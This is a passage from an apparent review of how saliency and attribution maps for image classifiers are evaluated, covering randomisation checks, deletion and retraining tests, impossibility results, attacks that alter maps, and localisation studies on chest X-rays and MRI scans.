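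A second objection concerns how researchers score the test. Some had begun to rank methods by how much their maps changed, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that such a ranking rewards noise. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

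where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Take variances of 1 and $C=0.01$. If a method's maps before and after randomisation have a covariance of 0.5, the factor is 0.50. If the "method" just draws fresh random dots each time, the covariance is about zero and the factor is 0.005. The dots get a far better score, although they have nothing to do with the network. Raw gradient maps are speckled, which probably flatters them in this test.

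Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when a network is randomised starting from the top layer. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. When the researchers randomised one layer of a network with skip connections that let signals bypass that layer, the scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. This suggests that the network had changed less than one would expect, and its maps should therefore have changed less too.

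Binder and colleagues asked why Guided Backprop did badly in the weight test but beat gradients and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the fall in the network's output. They accept that maps should depend on weights, but they advise using the weight test as a yes-or-no check and not to rank the methods that pass.

Even a clear pass on the randomisation test shows only that the map depends somehow on what the network has learned. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and drew the resulting dots would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees because its maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, but the test cannot support that conclusion.

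Grad-CAM shows how large the gap can be. It passed both of the 2018 tests, but *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) warns that methods of its family can highlight parts of an image that the rest of the network never uses. The cause is Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. Suppose a feature map is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the later layers use only the top-left cell. The gradient is then 1 in that cell and 0 in the other three, and the average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.25, so the bottom-right cell comes out exactly as warm as the top-left one, although nothing that happens there can affect the score.

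### Deletion and insertion

To find out whether a map highlights the right pixels, one has to tamper with the image. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two procedures for this in 2018. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the class as it goes. The score is the area under the resulting curve. In the insertion test, the program starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. (For segmentation there is no single class probability to follow, so the test needs another measure of output.)

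Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the intact image and then 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after the program has removed 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels. If straight lines join the points, the area under them is 0.25. If the program removed pixels in random order, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an area of 0.55. The pixels the map highlights therefore matter more than randomly chosen ones, provided the probability fell because the program removed them and not because of the values it put in their place.

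Petsiuk and colleagues knew that every way of removing pixels has drawbacks. Blurring a small region does little, because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings, so they replaced deleted pixels with a constant value. For insertion, they preferred to start from a blurred image, because a classifier might label an oval patch of uncovered pixels on a plain background as a balloon.

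These choices affect which method ranks first. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that the deletion and insertion tests rank different variants of Integrated Gradients first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that researchers calculated such measures inconsistently, that this could change the results significantly, and that the measures could be statistically unreliable for individual maps.

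Some related measures are easy to game. Average Drop, for example, measures how far the network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted part of the image, and a smaller fall counts as better. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) tested this measure with a sham method called Fake-CAM, which marks practically the entire image as important. On VGG-16, the average drop was 66.42 per cent for Grad-CAM, 26.13 per cent for the best real method in the comparison, and 0.15 per cent for Fake-CAM. Fake-CAM's map explains nothing, but it scored best because the network still received nearly the whole image.

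### ROAR: remove the pixels and retrain

A photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may misclassify it for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the damaged ones. A new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent. So most of the useful information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

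Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The further the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the map is supposed to be. Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They removed the useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the order look good, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 useless inputs were gone.

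On photographs, removing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random removal, but two variants of it were much better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

These results don't show that gradient maps are worse than guesswork, because ROAR tests a new network instead of the one the map describes. For example, every X-ray of a diseased lung might have the same telltale mark on the left and on the right, with the original network using only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left mark, so ROAR removes that mark from all the images. The new network then learns to use the one on the right, accuracy doesn't change, and the faithful map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the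 problem of duplicate information and recommend testing several levels of removal, but a faithful map here gives the right-hand mark no importance, so ROAR might not remove it until very late.

### ROAD: the holes give the answer away

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe another flaw in ROAR. When the label is whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map highlights the object, and ROAR cuts it out. The new network can still learn the label from the position of the hole. Its accuracy does not fall, so ROAR gives the map a low score even though the map correctly highlighted the object.

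Real photographs have the same problem. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white patterns showing which pixels a method would remove. On a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. This may partly explain why gradient maps did worse than random ones in 2018, since random masks contain no information about the class.

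Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the holes. The program replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}),$$

and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves all the equations together. With a constant fill, the ranking of eight methods when the program removed the most important pixels first bore no relation to the ranking when it removed the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes, and the test applied to the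 original network again.

ROAD does not settle the matter, though. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two masks that did not depend on any model. On photographs of 200 bird species, a retrained network was 71 per cent accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28 per cent accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. The accuracies differ because a network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours but can't reconstruct a bird that the rectangle has removed.

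Methods that produce smooth maps therefore have an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred maps from a range of methods, which cannot add any information about the network. Blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern. A better score is thus no proof that a map is more faithful. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each map's smoothness next to its score.

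### One classifier, four ways of hiding a patch

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, applies the deletion test to a current medical model. The classifier is a vision transformer that reads a scan of one breast as a series of slices and labels it "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The researchers compared seven attribution methods on 116 test samples, removing patches in steps of 5 per cent. They hid patches in four ways:

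- **Black masking** fills the patch with a value far darker than anything in the test scans.
- **White masking** fills it with a value far brighter than anything in them.
- **Minimum-intensity masking** fills it with the darkest value in that particular scan.
- **Attention masking** puts nothing in the patch's place. It blocks the patch from the attention computation, so the other tokens take in no information from it.

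The table gives the deletion scores for three of the methods and for a random ranking of the patches. Lower scores are better. Gradient Attention Rollout is attention rollout with the gradients of the class score added.

| Masking | Random ranking | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
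| Minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM appears barely better than a random ranking, scoring 0.347 against 0.355 with overlapping confidence intervals. With attention masking, it appears much better, scoring 0.336 against 0.512. The maps and the classifier are the same in both rows, and Grad-CAM's own score hardly changes. The gap widens almost entirely because the random ranking's score rises.

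The researchers think the black patches made the scans so unnatural that the order of removal stopped mattering. The scores fit this explanation. If a classifier gave every damaged scan the same three probabilities, its average confidence across the three classes would be exactly one third, because the probabilities add up to one. With black masking, all the scores lie between 0.346 and 0.358, just above a third. Apparently a few black patches anywhere were enough to break the classifier, so no map could do better than a random order. With attention masking, the classifier stayed confident for much longer when patches were removed at random, but still lost confidence quickly when the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest were removed first.

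Attention masking is therefore the more informative test here, and the researchers used it for the rest of their experiments. However, a network may not have trained on scans with missing patches either, and the method can't be used on convolutional networks because they have no attention computation from which to drop a patch. With any masking method, a deletion score is nearly meaningless without the score of a random ranking for comparison.

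The study concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the masking. The table supports this only weakly for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. They took the top two places under every masking, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The change is clearer for HiResCAM, which did slightly worse than random with black masking and much better than random with attention masking.

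Surprisingly, HiResCAM did much worse than Grad-CAM, even though its inventors designed it to be more faithful. Perhaps the averaging in Grad-CAM, which HiResCAM avoids, matters less in this network than the theory suggests. But Grad-CAM's map of a malignant case was also more diffuse than those of the other methods. Given the findings of Song and colleagues, it would be worth testing whether blurring HiResCAM's maps would close the gap.

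Much of Grad-CAM's lead over plain attention maps seems to have come from using class information. Plain attention maps ignore the class, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the model's confidence in one class. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout at 0.413, although averaging is a crude way to remove class information.

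The classifier was right in only 57 per cent of cases and found only 53 per cent of the malignant ones. The researchers reply that faithfulness concerns the model as it is, so a map can be faithful to a poor model. That is correct, but, as they concede, the same methods might not perform best with a better classifier. A faithful map of this classifier would also often show what it used to reach a wrong answer. In the malignant case they illustrate, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although the methods' deletion scores differed widely. Overlap with the regions that experts mark is a separate measurement and would not have revealed these differences.

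### Can any of these tests rank the methods?

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, tested a range of methods and metrics and concluded that existing evaluations do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison of saliency maps. They blame the assumptions built into the evaluations. Among the tests above, deletion with a black fill relies on the assumption that a black patch carries no information, and ROAR relies on the assumption that a new network will need the same pixels as the old one.

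The tests are more useful for narrower questions. A developer can randomise the weights to check whether a map depends on training. To check whether the highlighted regions of a scan matter to a particular network, the developer can delete them, fill the gaps in more than one way, and compare the result with those for a random ranking and a random block of the same size. A good result would show that, for that network and that way of removing regions, the output depends more on the highlighted regions than on others, but it would not show that the method can be trusted on another network.

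Zhang and colleagues also concluded that saliency maps do not contain enough information to explain a network's accuracy, how its classes relate, or what happens when someone modifies the image. If they are right, a map could pass every test of faithfulness and still leave most of a developer's questions about the model unanswered.

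## What can be concluded about a model from its saliency maps?

A saliency map that passes the randomisation and deletion tests may satisfy a developer that the highlighted pixels matter to the output. Even if the map was computed correctly, it often does not support the more specific conclusions people usually want to draw, such as that the model would be less confident if the highlighted patch were fainter, or that it recognises huskies by their fur.

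### A positive score where the output is falling

A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. Let

$$f(x)=4x(1-x),$$

with a baseline of 0, and let $x=0.75$. The output is 0.75 and the output at the baseline is 0. Integrated Gradients has to distribute this difference among the inputs, and there is only one, so the score is +0.75. SHAP gives the same score. It is natural to take this to mean that a larger $x$ gives a larger output. But the slope is $4-8x$, which is −2 at this point, and raising $x$ to 0.8 lowers the output to 0.64. The score correctly compares 0.75 with the baseline, but it does not describe what happens near 0.75.

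A second model, $g(x)=x$, has the same output (0.75) and the same score (+0.75) at $x=0.75$, but its slope is +1. Someone who has only the score cannot tell the two models apart. If they answer "raising $x$ lowers the output" with probability $q$, they are right about $f$ with probability $q$ and about $g$ with probability $1-q$. These probabilities add up to 1, so no way of using the score can be right more than half the time on both models.

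Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs). Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

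In the theorem, a user sees the scores for one image and has to decide whether a statement about the model's behaviour near that image is true, for example that brightening a certain pixel raises the output. Sensitivity is the probability that the user accepts the statement when it is true, and specificity is the probability that the user rejects it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the user follows,

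$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the map and guesses already achieves equality.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions like $f$, which rise and then fall between the baseline and the image. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If the user knew instead that the model was a straight line, a score of 0.75 over a distance of 0.75 would reveal a slope of 1. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The result also applies to scores for groups of pixels. For SHAP, the proof covers only the common version that fills in missing parts without regard to the visible parts.

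The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so a method could still be right about most of the networks people train. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen many cases of methods with plausible explanations failing in practice.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, and by definition they give the right answer for tiny changes. Grad-CAM and RISE are not complete either, but that is no evidence that they do better. A user who can run the model can also test it more directly by changing the input and looking at the output. In the example, one run at $x=0.8$ answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. An occlusion map is close to such a query if the question is what happens when a grey square covers a particular patch.

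### The same output with a different map

One might at least expect a saliency map to stay the same when the model's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift, so every later value in the network stayed the same.

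Suppose a white pixel with value 1 and a black pixel with value 0 both have a gradient of 2. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives them scores of 2 and 0. The shift lowers both pixel values by 1, so the scores become 0 and −2, and the highlighting moves from the digit to the background. Plain gradient maps did not change. Integrated Gradients changed when the baseline was an image of zeros, but not when it was an image of the darkest value in the data, because that baseline shifts along with the pixels.

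Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint hand-drawn cat to every image and cancelled it in the same way. With either baseline, the maps for a digit now showed a cat. The researchers conceded that a person would notice the cat and that normalising the images first could undo the shift. The problem can also arise in ordinary practice, because developers routinely rescale pixels before training, and a choice that does not affect the output can determine what a map highlights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a set of scores.

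Small changes to the image itself can do even more. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog, hardly visibly, until its map looked like the map for a photograph of a cat. If $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output, they searched for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2 .$$

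The first term makes the map resemble the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The search was run on 100 images for each of six methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop but not Grad-CAM, and it worked for all six. The predicted class stayed the same every time, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth.

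They attribute this to the shape of the surface formed by all the images that give the same output. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface. ReLU puts sharp creases in the surface, so a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. Replacing ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the map removes the creases. This recovered the original maps and made new attacks much harder, but the map now describes a slightly different network from the one in use.

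Some instability is unavoidable if a map is also supposed to tell people what to change. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always both point to a change that achieves what the user wants and vary only slightly when the input varies slightly. The function $f$ shows why. Suppose a user wants an output of 0.75 or less and can move $x$ by at most 0.25. From 0.49, only moving down works, because 0.24 gives 0.73 while 0.74 gives 0.77. From 0.51, only moving up works. A useful score therefore has to switch from negative to positive between these two points. It cannot pass gradually through zero, because zero would mean that no change helps, and at every point between them some change does.

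The owner of a model can also change the map by changing the model. Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and a model's outputs on real images do not determine its gradients in directions that lead away from those images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that an owner can use this freedom to train a model to produce almost any map they like. A reassuring map from a developer with an interest in the result is therefore weak evidence.

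Even without any manipulation, maps differ between equally good models. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained the same design repeatedly on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a better method cannot remove this problem. When two features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. A method that ranks the features the same way for both models is then wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. A map therefore describes one trained network and may no longer apply after retraining.

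### Prediction-Saliency Correlation in radiology

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) applied these attacks to medical images in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They used 191,229 chest radiographs, 202 of them as the test set, and 7,022 brain MRI images. Their measure, Prediction-Saliency Correlation (PSC), is the correlation between how much a model's prediction changes when an image is changed and how much its saliency map changes. A value of 1 means the map changes most when the prediction does, and 0 means the two changes are unrelated.

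The researchers altered the radiographs in two ways. In the first, a program searched for tiny changes that reversed the prediction but kept the map the same. In the second, the program kept the prediction the same but shifted the map towards a square in the top right corner. The table gives results for one network, a ResNet-152, averaged over five findings such as fluid around the lungs. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC on the original images was 0.88. Map similarity is the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical.

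| Method | Prediction attacked: AUC | Prediction attacked: similarity to original map | Map attacked: AUC | Map attacked: similarity to original map | Map attacked: similarity to the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

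An AUC of 0.03 means the model ranked nearly every pair of images the wrong way round, yet its maps looked much the same as before. Across seven methods and two networks, PSC never exceeded 0.26 in the first experiment or 0.13 in the second. The brain images led to similar conclusions. The researchers also tested a commercial prototype, whose inner workings they could not see, on images they had altered to fool their own models. Its AUC fell by only 8.6 per cent, with map similarities above 0.88, so the attack also worked on the prototype, but much less well.

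These PSC values describe worst cases, because a program built the images to separate the map from the prediction. They do not measure how closely maps follow predictions under ordinary noise. A map that stays the same when the prediction changes can still be correct. If the altered pixels make a diseased patch of lung count as healthy, the model may still be relying on that patch. A gradient map that highlights the empty corner correctly shows that tiny changes there would now move the score, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model based its diagnosis on the corner.

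Two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs, each an original and its altered copy, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience was right on 121 pairs and the one with 2 years on 63. Zhang, Chao and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps. But guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so neither radiologist did better than chance, and 63 is far too low to be bad luck. Unless unanswered pairs counted as errors, the less experienced radiologist probably could see a difference but usually mistook the altered image for the original.

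### Why a dog, or why a husky?

Even without an attack, a viewer can misread a saliency map by taking it as the answer to a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why a husky?") or contrastive ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class, such as husky, or a group of classes, such as dog. Most methods answer the pointwise question about a single class, but the usual display does not indicate this.

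An ordinary saliency map for a class can differ greatly from a contrastive map, which shows what separates that class from another. Suppose a network has one feature map that responds to a dog's snout and another that responds to a husky's facial markings, each with a strength of 1. Suppose also that Grad-CAM gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.3 for "husky", and 0.6 and −0.1 for "shih-tzu". The ordinary map for "husky" highlights the snout most strongly. A contrastive map uses the gradients of the difference between the two class scores, which here means subtracting the shih-tzu weights from the husky weights. The snout then gets 0, because it contributes equally to both scores, and the markings get 0.4. Someone who used the ordinary map to learn how the network separates the two breeds would wrongly pick the snout.

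Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to four types of question and designed a deletion score for each type. They tested ten combinations of method and network type on four networks and three collections of photographs. These are the scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with dogs as the example (higher is better). Iterated Integrated Attributions extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network.

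| Type of question | Iterated Integrated Attributions | Grad-CAM | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | 25.07 | 22.64 | 15.91 | 13.48 |
| Why a husky and not another dog? | 5.38 | 4.52 | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Why a dog? | 46.17 | 42.58 | 33.16 | 27.64 |
| Why a dog and not a cat? | 36.4 | 32.5 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

Each row comes from a different formula, so the higher numbers in the last two rows do not support the researchers' inference that questions about groups are easier to answer faithfully. Comparing methods within a row is sounder. The methods rank in the same order in every row, which suggests that the new scores add little to a choice between them. Iterated Integrated Attributions always ranked first, and three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop it.

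The tests also do not show how much worse an ordinary "Why a husky?" map does when the question is about the shih-tzu, because they scored each map only on the type of question it was made for. That comparison matters most to a user. No users took part in the tests, so although the worked example shows that a mismatch between map and question can mislead, how often it does so in practice is unknown.

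*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a different confusion, between what a model depends on and what is a sign of the disease. Let $Y$ be 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let $X_2$ be the exposure of the image, which has nothing to do with the disease. A suspicious patch has brightness $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best model adds the two, because $X_1+X_2=Y$, so it depends on the exposure. If the exposure is 0.4, the patch's brightness is 0.6 in a diseased patient and −0.4 in a healthy one, which makes the sums 1 and 0.

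Suppose a model uses a piece of background, which reflects only the exposure, to correct its reading of a patch. The model gives the exposure as much weight as the patch, and gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP can all mark such a feature as important. Those maps are faithful, since the model would fail without the feature. But a doctor who saw the background highlighted might reject the model, even though it was correcting for exposure exactly as it should.

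## Do the highlighted regions match what experts mark?

Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and its saliency map highlights the patch of lung that a radiologist has outlined as infected. Most people would count this in the network's favour. Researchers have made this into a test of localisation, which measures how much the highlighted regions overlap with regions that experts have marked. The test is popular because it doesn't require changing the model or the image, and doctors can easily understand the result. But using it to validate a model assumes that the map shows what the model used, and that the marked region is the only acceptable thing to use.

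### Measures of localisation

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). A threshold turns the map into a highlighted region $M$, and the program compares it with the expert's region $E$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap E|}{|M\cup E|}.$$

If the expert outlines 100 pixels and the map highlights 300, including 80 of the expert's, the union has 320 pixels and the IoU is 80/320, or 0.25. Precision, the share of highlighted pixels that the expert marked, is 80/300, or 0.27. Recall, the share of the expert's pixels that the map highlighted, is 80/100, or 0.80. Lowering the threshold for highlighting a pixel usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds. For a random map, this area roughly equals the fraction of the image that the lesion covers, so scores for small and large lesions are not directly comparable.

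The pointing game needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the expert's region, and the hit rate is the share of cases that are hits. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which tests a chest X-ray classifier, notes that this measure ignores the region's exact size and shape.

A coarse saliency map gets a low IoU on a small lesion even when it marks the right place. If an X-ray is 320 pixels wide and the map has 10 by 10 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A map that marks exactly the right cell for a nodule of 16 by 16 pixels gets an IoU of only 0.25. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of a Thai X-ray system, reports that only 0.13 of the heatmap area fell on the lesion for nodules, and explains that a heatmap of fixed scale inevitably covers too much. But it also reports finding 83 per cent of nodules at an IoU threshold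 of 0.5. IoU can never exceed the share of the heatmap that lies on the lesion, so if 0.13 is the average share, at most 26 per cent of the nodules could have reached 0.5, and the 83 per cent figure must rest on a looser criterion.

### CheXlocalize and the human benchmark

The best-known localisation study is CheXlocalize, which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published in October 2022. They tested seven attribution methods on ten kinds of finding in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, providing a human benchmark for the maps. The experts did not agree perfectly, and the highest human IoU for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

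Harvard Medical School summarised the result as heatmaps underperforming human clinicians. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24 per cent below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29 per cent below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent for IoU and 66 per cent for hit rate. The classifier was excellent at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's IoU for them was 0.16 and its most strongly highlighted point fell on a device only 36 per cent of the time.

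Size and shape explained part of the gap. In a simple regression, IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least elongated.

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and lung filled with fluid or pus (consolidation), but it did not significantly beat their hit rate on any finding. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that the benchmark radiologists drew tighter outlines than the reference radiologists, with a median of 68 per cent of the area. This may explain Grad-CAM's higher IoU, because a tight outline scores lower against a generous one even if it is in the right place, while a large, blurry map may score higher.

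In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) still found the gap four years later. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and tested Grad-CAM on 520 of the CheXlocalize findings. The hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, against 0.888 for the radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

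### How much can anatomy explain?

An enlarged heart covers a large area and is always in about the same place, so a map could score well on it without depending on the patient at all. As a baseline for this, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020; published in a radiology journal in 2021), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged all the expert regions from the training and validation images and used the result as the "map" for every patient. They also trained networks specifically to locate the disease, using expert outlines or boxes. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pneumonia.

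| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of eight attribution methods (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average expert region, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest of eight attribution methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only attribution method that significantly beat the fixed average picture on either disease, but it failed the weight randomisation test on both. Its maps for a randomised network resembled the original maps more than different patients' maps resembled one another. Both results may arise because XRAI scores whole regions whose borders come from the image, not the network. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but did not beat the average picture.

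Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On the structural similarity index, XRAI scored 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored 0.18 and 0.27. They counted low repeatability as a failure, but two equally good networks can rely on different pixels, so some disagreement between their maps may be correct. None of the eight methods passed every test. They advise anyone who wants to locate a disease to train a network to locate it, which seems right whatever one thinks of the other tests.

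Qiu used a stricter control for position. The program draws a box around each map's highlighted region, then shifts the box, places it at random or centres it in the image, without changing its size. A method passes on a finding only if its original boxes do significantly better than the best of the moved ones. On a large public collection, Grad-CAM and its close relative, class activation mapping, passed on two to four of seven findings. The program had to leave out an eighth finding, enlarged heart, because a moved box always counted as correct under the lenient rule that only a tenth of a box must lie inside the expert's. Radiologists passed on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings on CheXlocalize, which shows that it is possible to pass the control.

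Localisation scores also depend on the threshold used to turn a map into a box. In one of Qiu's comparisons on CheXlocalize, a new kind of map scored 5.6 percentage points worse than class activation mapping at the usual threshold, but about the same when the thresholds were set to give boxes of similar size. A localisation score is therefore difficult to interpret without its threshold and a position control.

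### Newer models and higher scores

A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, so a map can go wrong by highlighting the wrong slice. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network, a 3D ResNet, with attention maps from their own transformer. A radiologist who did not know which model had produced a map judged whether it highlighted a slice with the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core. These are the numbers of correct maps out of 50 for each kind of scan:

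| Scan and lesion | ResNet: slice | ResNet: core | Transformer: slice | Transformer: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, cancer | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Chest CT, nodule | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI, torn meniscus | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Total out of 150 | 37 | 0 | 136 | 57 |

The difference is too large to dismiss, even with only one radiologist and no measured overlap. But the researchers changed the model and the attribution method together, so we can't tell which one caused it. The ResNet was also a worse classifier, particularly for knees, with an AUC of 0.69 against the transformer's 0.85. Perhaps it had not learned to recognise a torn meniscus, in which case a faithful map could not have highlighted one. Even the transformer's knee maps almost never highlighted the tear, though they nearly always highlighted the right slice.

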